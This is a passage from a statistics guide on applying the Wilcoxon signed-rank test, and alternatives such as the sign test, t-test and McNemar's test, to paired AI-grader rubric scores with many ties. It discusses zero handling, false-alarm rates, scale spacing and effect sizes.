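One program may also count two differences as tied when another does not. Computers store most fractions only to about 16 digits, so two differences that should be equal may differ in the last digit. SciPy's manual has an example with four pairs whose differences are −0.025, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.05. When SciPy subtracts the scores itself, the three differences of size 0.05 come out slightly unequal and get separate ranks, and the one-sided p-value is 0.5625. Rounding the differences to three decimals makes those three tie, and the p-value becomes 0.5.

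This problem affects averaged rubric scores but not whole-number ones. If a grader scores each answer three times and the scores are averaged, improvements from 4 to 4⅓ and from 3 to 3⅓ should be the same size, but the stored differences are not equal. The same kind of error can also turn a zero difference into a tiny gain or loss. R Project (2026) announced in May that the development version of R will by default round values to seven significant digits before ranking and will treat near-zero differences as zero. Users of R 4.6 and SciPy have to round the differences themselves.

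### What to report

Programs also print different statistics for the same test. With the zeros dropped, the 200 prompts give a sum of 840 for the gains and 435 for the losses. R prints 840, SciPy prints the smaller sum, 435, for a two-sided test, and SAS prints 202.5, which is half of T. These numbers all lead to the same exact p-value, so a reader needs to know the settings rather than the statistic alone:

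- the program, function and version
- the rule for zeros, and how many there were
- midranks or another rule for tied sizes
- exact counting, random sign flips (with their number and the seed) or an approximation
- for an approximation, the curve and whether it included the tie and continuity corrections
- a one-sided or two-sided test
- any rounding of the differences before ranking

For the example, a developer could write: "Two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test in R 4.6.1, 150 of 200 differences were zero and removed before ranking, midranks, exact=TRUE, p = 0.035." Publishing the number of zeros and the number of gains and losses of each size is better still, because anyone can then recalculate the p-value under every rule in the table. On a five-level rubric, that takes at most nine counts.

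## Do ties cause false alarms, or do they hide real changes?

If two versions are exchangeable, ties cannot raise the false-alarm rate of an exact signed-rank test above its stated level. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in at most 5% of comparisons, whether 10% or 99% of pairs tie, and the true rate is often much lower when many pairs tie. False alarms can become too common if an approximate p-value is too small, or if the differences are asymmetric because the versions are not exchangeable. Ties can hide a real change, but how much they hide depends on why the pairs tie.

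### An exact test stays valid with any number of ties

If the two versions' scores are exchangeable, every pattern of signs is equally likely for a given set of zeros and non-zero sizes. A pattern's p-value is the share of patterns at least as extreme, so at most 5% of patterns can have a p-value of 0.05 or less. Because this holds for every set of zeros and sizes, the overall false-alarm rate is also at most 5%, however often the grader gives tied scores. This applies both to dropping zeros and to Pratt's method.

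The rate can fall well below 5% because there are only so many patterns. With a pass/fail grader, only the split between gains and losses matters:

| Non-zero differences | Split needed for p ≤ 0.05 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none is enough | 0% |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 8 to 0 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 4.1% |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 3.3% |

Suppose a developer uses 20 prompts and 80% of pairs tie. A significant result requires at least six non-zero differences. Only one comparison in five will have that many, and the overall false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. A rubric with more levels gives differences of several sizes, so T can take more values, which usually brings the rate closer to 5%.

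### Approximate p-values can be too small

The normal curve doesn't have this protection. If a pass/fail grader records 32 gains and 18 losses on 500 prompts, R 4.6 gives a p-value of 0.048 by default, while the exact value is 0.065. Calling a 32–18 split significant therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 6.5% when there are 50 non-zero differences. With 49, the normal curve requires a split of at least 32–17 and the rate is 4.4%, so these errors partly cancel over many comparisons.

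False alarms are a more serious problem when very few pairs differ. With four gains and no losses, the exact p-value is 0.125, but the normal approximation without a continuity correction gives z = 4/√4 = 2 and a p-value of 0.046. The t-test has the same problem: with four one-level gains and 496 ties, it gives a p-value of 0.045.

This affects how to read the main simulation of paired scores on a short scale. In *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, Derrick and White (2017) studied survey questions with five ordered answers. They drew pairs of normally distributed values with a chosen correlation and used four fixed cut points to turn each value into a score. For each condition, they generated 10,000 samples of 10 to 50 pairs and tested them at the 5% level. The table shows their false-alarm rates for exchangeable scores, with tie rates calculated from their design.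 In the "mostly top" rows, 67% of scores are at the highest level.

| Scores | Correlation | Pairs | Ties | Zeros dropped | Pratt's method | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0 | 10 | 20% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Evenly spread | 0.75 | 10 | 43% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Mostly top | 0 | 10 | 49% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Mostly top | 0.75 | 10 | 66% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Mostly top | 0.75 | 20 | 66% | 2.7% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
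| Mostly top | 0.75 | 30 | 66% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

Derrick and White conclude that Pratt's method keeps the false alarm rate closer to the intended 5% than dropping zeros does, and that the t-test is robust. The tie rate in the last three rows is close to what Landesberg found with GPT-5, so the study is relevant to AI graders.

For samples of 10 pairs, however, the apparent advantage of Pratt's method comes from the normal curve rather than from its treatment of zeros. When 66% of the pairs tie, only about 8% of samples have six or more non-zero differences, so an exact test would give a false alarm in at most 0.4% of samples under either rule. The 4.0% in the table is ten times that, and nearly all of it comes from samples with four or five non-zero differences that all share a sign. Under Pratt's method, these samples are significant if the p-value comes from the normal curve without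 a continuity correction. Derrick and White say they applied the correction, but their printed rates for Pratt's method fit only if they did not. By 30 pairs, the three tests differ much less.

Derrick and White's follow-up study, *Methods for comparing the responses from a Likert question*, includes samples of only five pairs. With evenly spread scores on five levels and a correlation of 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 1.0% with zeros dropped, 1.9% with Pratt's method and 4.2% with the t-test. With most scores at the top, the rates were 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.0%. An exact signed-rank test cannot reject with five pairs, so the signed-rank false alarms here come from the approximation.

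In the same study, power averaged over samples of 5, 10, 20 and 30 pairs was 62% with zeros dropped, 71% with Pratt's method and 75% with the t-test. These averages are a poor guide to power in a comparison on hundreds of prompts, because a quarter of the conditions had only five pairs, and a test that cannot reject the null hypothesis with five pairs can average at most 75%.

Meek, Ozgur and Dunning (2007), in *Comparison of the t vs. Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test for Likert Scale Data*, also found the signed-rank test cautious in small samples. They generated 27,850 samples of 5, 10 or 15 scores on five-level and seven-level scales, and tested each sample against a fixed mean rather than a second set of scores. With 15 scores on the five-level scale, the signed-rank test gave false alarms 2.1% of the time and the t-test 4.6%. The t-test detected a true difference of half a level in about 46%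 of samples, compared with 39% for the signed-rank test. With 15 scores on the seven-level scale, the false-alarm rates were 4.8% for the signed-rank test and 6.4% for the t-test.

Zeros explain much of the gap between the two tests in the smallest samples. A score became a zero if it equalled the fixed mean, which could happen when the mean was a whole number such as 3 but not when it was 2.5. Meek and colleagues compared how often the two tests rejected at the 10% level in samples of five. On the five-level scale, the t-test rejected significantly more often, at the 1% level, in all 13 comparisons with a whole number and in none of the 12 with a half. With five scores, the signed-rank test can reject at the 10% level only if none of the differences is zero. If scores centre on 3, the study's model puts 37.5% of them at exactly 3, so only about one sample in ten meets that condition.

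### Asymmetric differences with equal averages

All the simulations of paired scores above used exchangeability as the null hypothesis. Urbano instead tests the null hypothesis that the two systems have equal average scores, and argues that researchers who choose the signed-rank test usually want to know about averages.

Urbano first looked for the source of the test's reputation in 25 statistics textbooks. Eleven were general, six covered non-parametric methods (a loose name for methods that don't assume a particular distribution such as the normal), and eight were written for particular fields. Eighteen of the 25 said non-parametric methods make no assumptions of one kind or another, and the other seven said they make few or fewer. A reader of just one of these books would have about a 50% chance of never learning that the signed-rank test assumes symmetry. The books were also misleading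 about the t-test. Only two applied its normality assumption to the mean, which is what matters in practice, and five applied it to the raw scores instead of the differences. Ten offered a table or decision tree for choosing a test, and most of these contrasted parametric with non-parametric methods or based the choice on the data's level of measurement. Those based on level of measurement usually recommended the signed-rank test for ordinal data, meaning scores that have an order but no fixed distance between them.

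Urbano then drew 100,000 samples of each size from four distributions that are far from normal but have a mean of zero, and tested them at the 5% level. The results for two of them were:

| Differences | Test | n = 5 | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, symmetric | t-test | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Discrete, symmetric | Signed-rank | 0% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
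| Asymmetric | t-test | 8.4% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Asymmetric | Signed-rank | 0% | 11.7% | 62.9% | 100% |

Heavy tails and several peaks did no more harm than discreteness. Only asymmetry broke the signed-rank test, and larger samples made it worse.

The reason lies in an equivalent way to calculate the test. Without ties, the sum of the positive ranks equals the number of pairs of differences whose sum is positive, counting each difference paired with itself. Let P be the chance that two differences picked at random have a positive sum. Symmetry about zero makes P one half, but a mean of zero does not. If P is not one half, the expected value of z is approximately:

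Average z = √(3n) × (P − ½)

The error does not shrink as n grows, so the average z grows in size with the square root of n. If P is about 0.06 away from one half, the average z is about 0.7 in size at n = 50, 2.3 at n = 500 and 7.2 at n = 5,000. These values reproduce Urbano's three rates almost exactly. The t-test does not have this problem because the average of many differences is close to normal even if the differences are skewed.

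To find out how much asymmetry occurs in practice, Urbano took 1,209 sets of search results from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, and compared them in 53,703 pairs. Skewness measures asymmetry and is zero for a symmetric distribution. The typical pair had a skewness of about 0.5 in either direction, and one in a hundred had 3 or more. Urbano simulated differences with these amounts of skewness and a mean of zero:

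| Skewness | t-test, n = 50 | Signed-rank, n = 50 | Signed-rank, n = 500 | Signed-rank, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.1% | 5.2% | 7.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 6.1% | 15.6% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 9.2% | 45.2% | 100% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 31.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 49.3% | 100% | 100% |

With 50 pairs and typical skewness, the signed-rank test is only slightly inaccurate. The case against it is strongest for large samples and more skewed comparisons.

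None of Urbano's discrete cases had as many zeros as AI graders produce. The coarsest had 11 possible differences, and its formula allows at most 25% of differences to be zero, compared with 66.5% in Landesberg's study. Urbano's good result at the 5% level therefore does not by itself cover rubric scores. The sign-flip argument does cover them, as long as the differences are symmetric and the p-value is exact.

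If the analyst drops the zeros, n in these tables corresponds to the number of non-zero differences, so a comparison on 5,000 prompts with 90% ties would behave like a sample of 500. The relevant skewness is then that of the non-zero differences.

### Why another group recommends the signed-rank test

Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019) contradict Urbano's conclusion in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. They built statistical models of 268 TREC entries. To simulate a true null hypothesis, they used the same model to produce two sets of search results for 50 queries, then scored both sets and tested the difference. They repeated this 1,000 times for each entry. The signed-rank test's false-alarm rate was close to 5%, and the t-test's was lower. To simulate real improvements, they raised the scores that a model gave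 to relevant documents by up to 30%. The signed-rank test and the sign test detected the improvement more often than the t-test did. Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2021), in *Testing the Tests*, used another simulation method and again recommended the signed-rank test as the standard test.

Two outputs from the same model are exchangeable by construction, so their differences are symmetric. Urbano gives this as the likely reason Parapar and colleagues saw no excess of false alarms. Both findings can be right, because the signed-rank test keeps its error rate when the null hypothesis is that the two systems are interchangeable, but may not when it is only that they have the same average.

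Two systems can have identical score distributions and still not be exchangeable. Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021), in *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate*, reanalysed 25 million simulated comparisons in which both systems had the same distribution of scores. The simulations differed in how one system's score on a query depended on the other's. In one family of models, which allowed this dependence to be asymmetric, the signed-rank test had an estimated false-alarm rate of 15.2% for one common measure of search quality. In an example from that family, the score differences had a skewness of −2.66 even though the two systems had the same score distribution.

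A three-level rubric shows how this can happen. Suppose that of 60 prompts, 20 rise from 1 to 2 under the new version, 20 rise from 2 to 3 and 20 fall from 3 to 1. Each version has 20 scores at each level, so their averages are identical. But there are 40 gains of one level and 20 losses of two. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.013 in favour of the new version, while the signed-rank test gives a z of −0.73, slightly in favour of the old one.

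### Scores at the top level

An answer that already has the top score can only stay there or fall. If the versions are exchangeable, scores that cluster at the top don't cause false alarms, because a fall from 5 to 3 is as likely as a rise from 3 to 5. If the versions are not exchangeable, those chances can differ, and the top of the scale limits which changes can offset each other.

Suppose the old version scores 5 on most of 1,000 prompts but fails completely on a few. The new version fixes 20 of these failures, raising them from 1 to 5, and slips from 5 to 4 on 80 other prompts. The remaining 900 pairs tie. The gains add up to 80 levels and so do the losses, so the average has not changed. The tests disagree sharply:

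Dropping zeros: T = 20 × 90.5 − 80 × 40.5 = −1,430, z = −2.63, p = 0.008

Pratt's method: T = 20 × 990.5 − 80 × 940.5 = −55,430, z = −5.83, p < 0.00001

Paired t-test: mean difference = 0, t = 0, p = 1

In repeated comparisons with 100 non-zero differences, each with an 80% chance of being a one-level loss and a 20% chance of being a four-level gain, the signed-rank test with zeros dropped rejects about 74% of the time. Pratt's method with 900 zeros rejects almost always, and the t-test rejects about 6% of the time. Pratt's method does worst because, with this many zeros, it gives a four-level gain only 5% more weight than a one-level loss. The sign test gives them equal weight. With many ties, the danger that Urbano describes can therefore be greater for Pratt's method and the sign test than for the signed-rank test with zeros dropped.

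The same arithmetic can make a version look better when it has many small gains and a few severe losses. In both cases the versions are not exchangeable, so a significant result is a false alarm only if it is read as a difference in average score.

### How many pairs must differ?

With a tie rate of 90%, a developer needs 60 prompts to get the minimum of six non-zero differences on average, and 103 for a 95% chance of getting at least six.

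With 500 prompts and 90% ties, the result depends on the 50 pairs whose scores differ. A sign test needs a split of at least 33 to 17 to reach significance at the 0.05 level, because the exact p-value is 0.033 for that split and 0.065 for 32 to 18. The signed-rank test can reach significance with a less lopsided split if the larger changes favour the new version. In the 200-prompt example, 30 gains and 20 losses gave an exact p-value of 0.035 with zeros dropped.

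How ties affect power depends on what stays the same as ties become more common. The next table gives the power of the sign test on 500 prompts in two situations, assuming that the number of non-zero differences equals its expected value. In the first, the new version scores higher on 60% of the prompts where the scores differ. In the second, it scores higher on an average of 20 more prompts than it scores lower on, which is 4% of all prompts.

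| Tie rate | Non-zero differences | Gains needed | Power if 60% of changes are gains | Power if gains exceed losses by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 141 | 89% | 24% |
| 75% | 125 | 74 | 61% | 43% |
| 90% | 50 | 33 | 24% | 78% |
| 95% | 25 | 18 | 15% | Over 99% |

In the first situation, ties hide the improvement because they leave fewer changes to count, and each remaining change is still only modestly more likely to be an improvement than a decline. This would happen if the two versions behaved alike on more prompts and the new version was no more likely to be better on the rest.

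In the second situation, ties make the improvement easier to detect. When half of the pairs tie, an excess of 20 gains means an expected split of 135 gains to 115 losses, which could easily be chance. When 90% tie, the same excess means 35 gains to 15 losses, because the additional ties have replaced gains and losses that cancelled out and only added noise. A targeted fix that leaves most answers unchanged could produce this pattern.

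Derrick and White simulated a similar case, moving one set of scores up by about half a standard deviation before cutting the values into five levels. With 30 pairs and uncorrelated scores, about 20% of pairs tied and the signed-rank test with zeros dropped had a power of 44%. With a correlation of 0.75, about 38% tied but the power was 90%. Strongly correlated scores tie more often, but pairing them also removes more of the variation they share. A high tie rate therefore doesn't by itself mean low power. The test does lose power when a grader rounds away real differences, and the loss depends on how coarse the grader's levels are, as the efficiency figures for rounded measurements showed.

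For planning, the number of non-zero differences is a better guide than the number of prompts. To reach 80% power, a sign test needs about 200 non-zero differences if the new version wins 60% of them, and about 50 if it wins 70%. If 90% of prompts are ties, that takes about 2,000 prompts in the first case and 500 in the second.

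## What does a significant result say about the new version?

A significant result is evidence that the two versions are not exchangeable and that the balance of ranks favours one of them. Whether that version is better depends on how many small gains should make up for one large loss. In the signed-rank test, the number of small gains that offset a large loss depends on how many changes of each size occur in the sample, rather than on anyone's choice.

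### How much more does a large change count?

Suppose 30 scores change by one level and 10 change by two. If the analyst drops the zeros, the midranks are 15.5 and 35.5, so a two-level change counts 2.3 times as much as a one-level change. With 5 one-level changes and 50 two-level changes, the midranks are 3 and 30.5, and a two-level change counts about 10 times as much. For s small changes and b big ones, the ratio is:

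Ratio = 2 + (b − 1)/(s + 1)

The people who wrote the rubric chose neither 2.3 nor 10. They may have thought of two levels as twice as important as one, or considered a two-level fall too serious for any number of small gains to offset.

The formula does not include the size of the bigger changes. If all 10 were four levels instead of two, their midrank would still be 35.5.

*The uniform general signed rank test and its design sensitivity* (2019) describes a family of statistics that weight each difference by a function of its rank. A constant function gives the sign test, and the rank itself gives the Wilcoxon test. The normal scores test replaces each rank with the matching quantile of the absolute value of a normal variable, which gives the highest ranks extra weight.

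### 300 small gains and 100 large losses

The weights matter most when a new version makes many answers slightly safer and a few much more dangerous. Suppose that on a five-level safety rubric, the new version scores one level higher than the old one on 300 of 1,000 prompts, three levels lower on 100 and the same on 600. The gains and losses each total 300 levels, so the mean change is zero.

Dropping zeros: T = 300 × 150.5 − 100 × 350.5 = 10,100, z = 2.3

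Pratt's method: T = 300 × 750.5 − 100 × 950.5 = 130,100, z = 8.1

Sign test: (300 − 100)/√400, z = 10

All three favour the new version, and all three are significant. If a three-level loss counts r times as much as a one-level gain, then z = (300 − 100r)/√(300 + 100r²), which is zero when r is 3:

| Analysis | Weight of a three-level loss (r) | z |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 1 | 10.0 |
| Pratt's method | 1.27 | 8.1 |
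| Dropping zeros | 2.33 | 2.3 |
| Sum of the actual differences | 3 | 0 |
| Normal scores, zeros dropped | 3.2 | −0.5 |
| Each loss counted as ten gains | 10 | −6.9 |

If a developer counts a three-level loss as ten times as bad as a one-level gain is good, the same scores are strong evidence for the old version. Each row is a valid test of exchangeability if the analyst fixes the weights in advance, and exchangeability is false here. The rows differ because their weights measure different things about the change.

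The sign test checks whether the new version wins more often than it loses, regardless of the size of the change. The new version won on 300 of the 400 prompts where the scores differed.

With zeros dropped, the signed-rank statistic T is the number of pairs of changed prompts whose differences add up to a gain, minus the number whose differences add up to a loss. The pairs include each prompt paired with itself. Two gains always add up to a gain, which gives 45,150 pairs. Any pair that contains a loss adds up to a loss, because −3 outweighs +1, which gives 35,050 pairs. T is therefore 10,100. It would be the same if the 100 losses were of two or four levels, because a loss of two levels also outweighs any single gain.

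Pratt's method adds the pairs that contain one changed prompt and one tied prompt. The sum of the two score differences in such a pair has the sign of the change, so the contribution of these pairs depends only on the number of gains minus the number of losses. They add 600 × (300 − 100) = 120,000 to T, which is 92% of its total. With this many ties, Pratt's method tests almost the same thing as the sign test.

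The paired t-test checks whether the average score has changed, and here it has not. The test treats the grader's levels as equally spaced, so three one-level gains exactly cancel one three-level loss.

None of these tests measures whether severe failures have become more common. Weighting losses more heavily does not solve this, because enough small gains can offset them at any fixed weight. Even at a weight of ten, 1,000 one-level gains would cancel the 100 losses. If only three answers in 1,000 became dangerous while 300 others improved slightly, every test in the table would strongly favour the new version.

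The developer also can't count severe failures from the paired differences alone. A fall from 5 to 3 and a fall from 3 to 1 are both −2, but only the second may produce a harmful answer. The developer has to define in advance which levels are severe, then use the scores themselves to count the prompts that moved into and out of those levels. If levels 1 and 2 are severe, all 100 losses in the example are new severe failures, because each is a three-level fall, which can only end at 1 or 2. A one-level gain removes a severe failure only if it takes an answer from 2 to 3. If 10 of the 300 gains did so, the new version has 90 more severe failures than the old one.

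### Is a step from 1 to 2 as big as a step from 4 to 5?

The signed-rank test treats every one-level step as equal, although the rubric may only define the order of its levels. For example, QH-Bench's definitions don't establish that the step from −2 to −1 is the same size as the step from +1 to +2.

The psychologist Stanley Stevens described the general problem in 1946. On an ordinal scale, any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the differences between values also have meaning. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) states that the sign test needs only an ordinal scale but the signed-rank test needs an interval scale. *Multiplication-Combination Tests for Incomplete Paired Data* (2018) likewise calls the signed-rank test "no test for ordinal data", because it uses differences.

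Textbooks disagree about which kind of scale the signed-rank test requires. Urbano found one that requires an interval scale and another that requires an "ordered metric" scale, which is weaker than interval but stronger than ordinal. On an ordered metric scale, people can tell which of two gaps is larger, but not necessarily by how much. That is enough for the signed-rank test because it uses the sizes of the differences only to rank them.

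Relabelling a single level shows what is at stake. In the 200-prompt example, suppose 10 of the 40 one-level changes were between levels 4 and 5, with 2 gains and 8 losses, and none of the two-level changes involved level 5. The analyst now changes the number that stands for the top level and leaves the order of the levels alone:

| Number for the top level | Zeros dropped | Pratt's method | t-test | Sign test |
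|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.125 | 0.044 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If the top level is relabelled from 5 to 6, a drop from the top level to 4 becomes as large as a two-level change elsewhere on the scale, and the eight such drops cancel most of the new version's advantage. If the top level is relabelled 4.5 instead, those drops get the lowest ranks. The sign test result stays the same under both relabellings because neither turns a gain into a loss.

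Changes in spacing also affect results on real data. Ferrante and colleagues took scores from evaluations of search systems and replaced them with equally spaced values in the same order. One of the measures, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant search result, so it falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 as that result moves down the list. On this measure, the signed-rank test originally found 4,578 significant differences among 8,256 pairs of systems. With equal spacing, 479 of those were no longer significant and 362 other pairs became significant. The t-test result changed for 1,357 pairs and the sign test result for none. Reciprocal rank is an extreme case because its steps shrink so quickly. For similar measures with more even steps, the signed-rank changes amounted to 2–8% of the original number of significant pairs. These figures show how sensitive the test is to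 spacing, but not which spacing is right.

The signed-rank test ranks differences, so taking logarithms of the data can change its result. For example, a fall from 100 epileptic seizures to 80 is larger than a fall from 10 to 2, but after taking natural logarithms the first fall is 0.22 and the second is 1.61. Some descriptions of the test deny this, including *Bayesian Latent-Normal Inference for the Rank Sum Test, the Signed Rank Test* (van Doorn, Ly and colleagues, 2017), which states that the test gives the same result whether or not the analyst takes logarithms of seizure counts. That is true of tests that rank the original values.

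An analyst who wants to try other numbers for the levels should change them after grading, because new numbers in the prompt can alter the grader's judgements as well as the spacing between levels. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), researchers reversed the numbering of the levels in the instructions to AI graders and then converted the scores back. In all 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, the converted scores disagreed with the original ones at least as much as scores from a repeated grading did, and no grader was fully unaffected.

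### The case for using the numbers anyway

A significant result on rubric scores is not enough to conclude that the new version is better, because a different set of numeric labels could favour the old one. Many people treat evenly numbered rubrics as interval scales, and leaderboards routinely do so when they average the scores. The statistical argument for this goes back to Frederic Lord, who wrote in 1953 that numbers "don't remember where they came from". His point does justify the p-value, since the sign-flip argument holds for any labels fixed in advance.

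Moffat (2022) gives a better reason to trust the numbers assigned to ordered levels. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* argues that they are valid if something outside the data justifies each one, and that the steps between them need not be equal. A university's four professorial ranks are ordinal, but their weekly salaries of $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 are real amounts, so averaging them makes sense. Conference organisers may likewise turn referees' verdicts into numbers, with a wider gap between "weak reject" and "weak accept" than between other neighbouring verdicts, if they fix the numbers before looking at the outcome and can defend them.

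A developer could do the same for a rubric, for example by deciding before the evaluation that an answer that enables danger is as bad as ten that are merely unhelpful. But that is a reason to analyse the agreed values directly, because the signed-rank test would replace them with ranks, and a loss worth ten gains might then count as only 2.3 gains.

Survey researchers have a similar dispute about Likert items, which ask people how strongly they agree with a statement. *Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation of the correspondence* (Hirsch, Keller and colleagues, 2011) summarises the positions. Jamieson holds that the answers are strictly ordinal. Carifio and Perla reply that researchers can use a t-test on sums of several items, but should rarely analyse single items. Norman considers such tests robust enough for Likert data in general. A score from one rubric is closer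 to a single item than to a sum, so Carifio and Perla's argument gives little support for using a t-test on it.

Some recent work on AI graders favors treating scores as ordinal. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does so explicitly. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordinal scores as interval data can reverse the direction of an estimated effect, and that collecting more data does not fix this.

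One proposed repair, Diana Kornbrot's rank difference test, makes the result independent of the labels. *Kornbrot's Rank Difference Test* (Klamer, 2025) implements it for R. The test ranks all the scores from both versions together, subtracts these ranks within each pair, and applies the signed-rank test to the differences. Relabelling cannot change the ranks, but the distance between two levels now depends on how many answers scored there. Suppose that of 400 scores, 10 are at level 1, 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3, 60 at level 4 and 300 at level 5. The midranks of the levels are then 5.5, 15.5, 30.5, 70.5 and 250.5. A drop from 5 to 4 is a difference of 180, and a drop from 4 to 1 is a difference of only 65. On a safety test where most answers get the top score, this procedure would therefore rank a minor slip above a serious failure.

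A simpler check is to repeat the analysis with several spacings that the rubric's authors would accept. If the new version comes out ahead under all of them, the conclusion does not depend on the labels. If it comes out ahead only when the top step is small, the rubric's authors have to decide how large that step is, since a statistical test cannot determine it.

### How large is the improvement?

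A p-value does not measure the size of a change, so researchers often add an effect size. A common one for this test is the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation, which is T divided by the sum of all the ranks that enter it. It runs from −1, when every change is a loss, to 1, when every change is a gain. In the 200-prompt example, the rule for zeros changes it considerably:

Dropping zeros: 405/1,275 = 0.32

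Pratt's method: 1,905/8,775 = 0.22

The net share of prompts improved is simpler. The new version scored higher on 30 of the 200 prompts and lower on 20, so the net share is 10/200 = 0.05, or five more gains than losses per hundred prompts.

These three numbers describe the same scores, but the first is six times the last, mainly because their denominators differ. Both rank-biserial correlations describe only the 50 prompts where the scores changed, while the net share describes all 200. If the developer added 800 prompts on which the versions tied, the correlation with zeros dropped would stay at 0.32 and the net share would fall to 0.01. Pratt's version would fall only to 0.20, which is the net share among the changed prompts (10/50).

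Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, also describes the probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen pair shows a gain. Leaving out the ties gives 30/50 = 0.60. Counting each tie as half a gain gives (30 + 75)/200 = 0.525. Peres cites a recommendation to report both, which is sensible here because the gap between them reflects how many pairs tied.

Verbal labels for effect sizes make the choice look less important than it is. By one set of thresholds that Peres lists, a rank-biserial correlation of 0.32 is "medium" and 0.22 is "small". A probability of superiority of 0.60 is "small", and 0.525 is too low for any label. Peres warns that these labels may not match practical importance.

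The formulas can also give wrong results when there are zeros. Peres calculates the rank-biserial correlation by dividing by N(N + 1), where N is the number of pairs. This works in Peres's example, which has no zeros. In the 200-prompt example, an analyst who drops the zeros but still enters 200 for N would get 0.02 instead of 0.32. Another effect size, r, is z divided by the square root of N, so it is 0.30 if N counts only the 50 nonzero pairs and 0.15 if it counts all 200.

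An effect size is hard to interpret without its formula and the counts behind it, because its name may not make clear what it measures. van Doorn and colleagues describe the rank-biserial correlation as the share of gains minus the share of losses, which leaves out the ranks. Their example has three differences of +1, −1 and +3. The rank-biserial correlation is 3/6, or 0.5, and the share of gains minus the share of losses is 1/3, but they print 2/3.

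### Why the median difference is often zero

Many sources, including 11 of the 25 textbooks Urbano reviewed, describe the signed-rank test as a test of whether the median difference is zero. When many scores are tied, this description can make a correct result look like a mistake.

Hirsch and colleagues compared how doctors and patients rated the same consultations in general practice. Both rated six statements, such as whether the doctor had helped the patient understand all the information, from 1 (totally agree) to 5 (totally disagree). For every statement, the median difference was zero, but the signed-rank test was significant (p < 0.001). Hirsch and colleagues concluded from the zero medians that the test results were "not appropriate".

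The ratings for the first statement show why the medians are the misleading part. Of 506 pairs, 280 gave the same rating. The doctor was less satisfied in 196 pairs and the patient in only 30:

| Size of the difference | Doctor less satisfied | Patient less satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 186 | 24 |
| 2 levels | 5 | 5 |
| 3 levels | 5 | 1 |

When more than half of the pairs tie, the median difference has to be zero. Here it would be zero even if the doctor had been less satisfied in all 226 untied pairs. Doctors and patients tied in more than half of the pairs for four of the six statements. For the other two, they tied in 47% and 49.5% of pairs, and the median was still zero because neither side was less satisfied in more than half of the pairs.

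The signed-rank test responds to the imbalance of 196 to 30. Dropping the zeros from the 506 pairs gives T = 17,985, with a standard deviation of 1,761 and z = 10.2. This overstates the evidence because each doctor rated many consultations, so the pairs are not independent. To account for this, Hirsch and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of the 44 doctors before applying the test, which gave an absolute z of 4.56. Their medians seem to come from the individual pairs, so the reported test and medians also describe different data.

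The pseudomedian is a summary closer to what the test measures. Klamer's manual defines it as the median of the averages of all pairs of differences. For the first statement, the pseudomedian is half a level, with the doctors less satisfied. The ordinary median difference is zero, and the mean difference is 0.34 levels.

Hirsch and colleagues were right to question whether the difference mattered. About 97% of the paired ratings for the first statement were within one level of each other, and most disagreements were between "strongly agree" and "agree". They considered this a high level of agreement in practice, even though the effect size r was "large" for the six statements (0.64 to 0.79). They attributed these values to the large sample, but r already divides z by the square root of the sample size. The averaging is a more likely cause, because it removed much of the variation between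 individual consultations. A small difference that recurred across most of the 44 doctors therefore produced a large r.

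## Which other analyses suit scores with many ties?

The choice depends on what the developer wants to know. To find out which version wins when their scores differ, the analyst can leave ties out. To find out how much the new version changes overall, the analyst has to keep them in. The table applies the main alternatives to the 200 prompts with 150 ties, 30 gains and 20 losses:

| Analysis | What it estimates | Role of a tie | Result |
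|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Change in the pass rate | None in the p-value | 5.5 points, p = 0.043 (with an assumed pass mark) |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | Average change in levels | Adds nothing to the sum | 0.09 levels, p = 0.056 |
| Net share improved | Gains minus losses, per prompt | Stays in the denominator | 5 points, 95% interval −1.9 to 11.9 |
| Ordered logit on the differences | Shift in log-odds | Middle category | 0.25, p = 0.125 |
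| Bayesian signed-rank test | Probability of practical equality | Counts towards equality | Close to 1 |

### McNemar's test for pass/fail scores

With a pass/fail grader, the analyst counts the prompts that only the new version passes (u) and those that only the old version passes (d). These are the discordant pairs. The exact McNemar test is the sign test on these pairs. For larger counts, analysts often compare the following statistic with a chi-squared distribution:

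χ² = (|u − d| − 1)²/(u + d)

Chandrahas's library uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and this approximation from 25 upwards.

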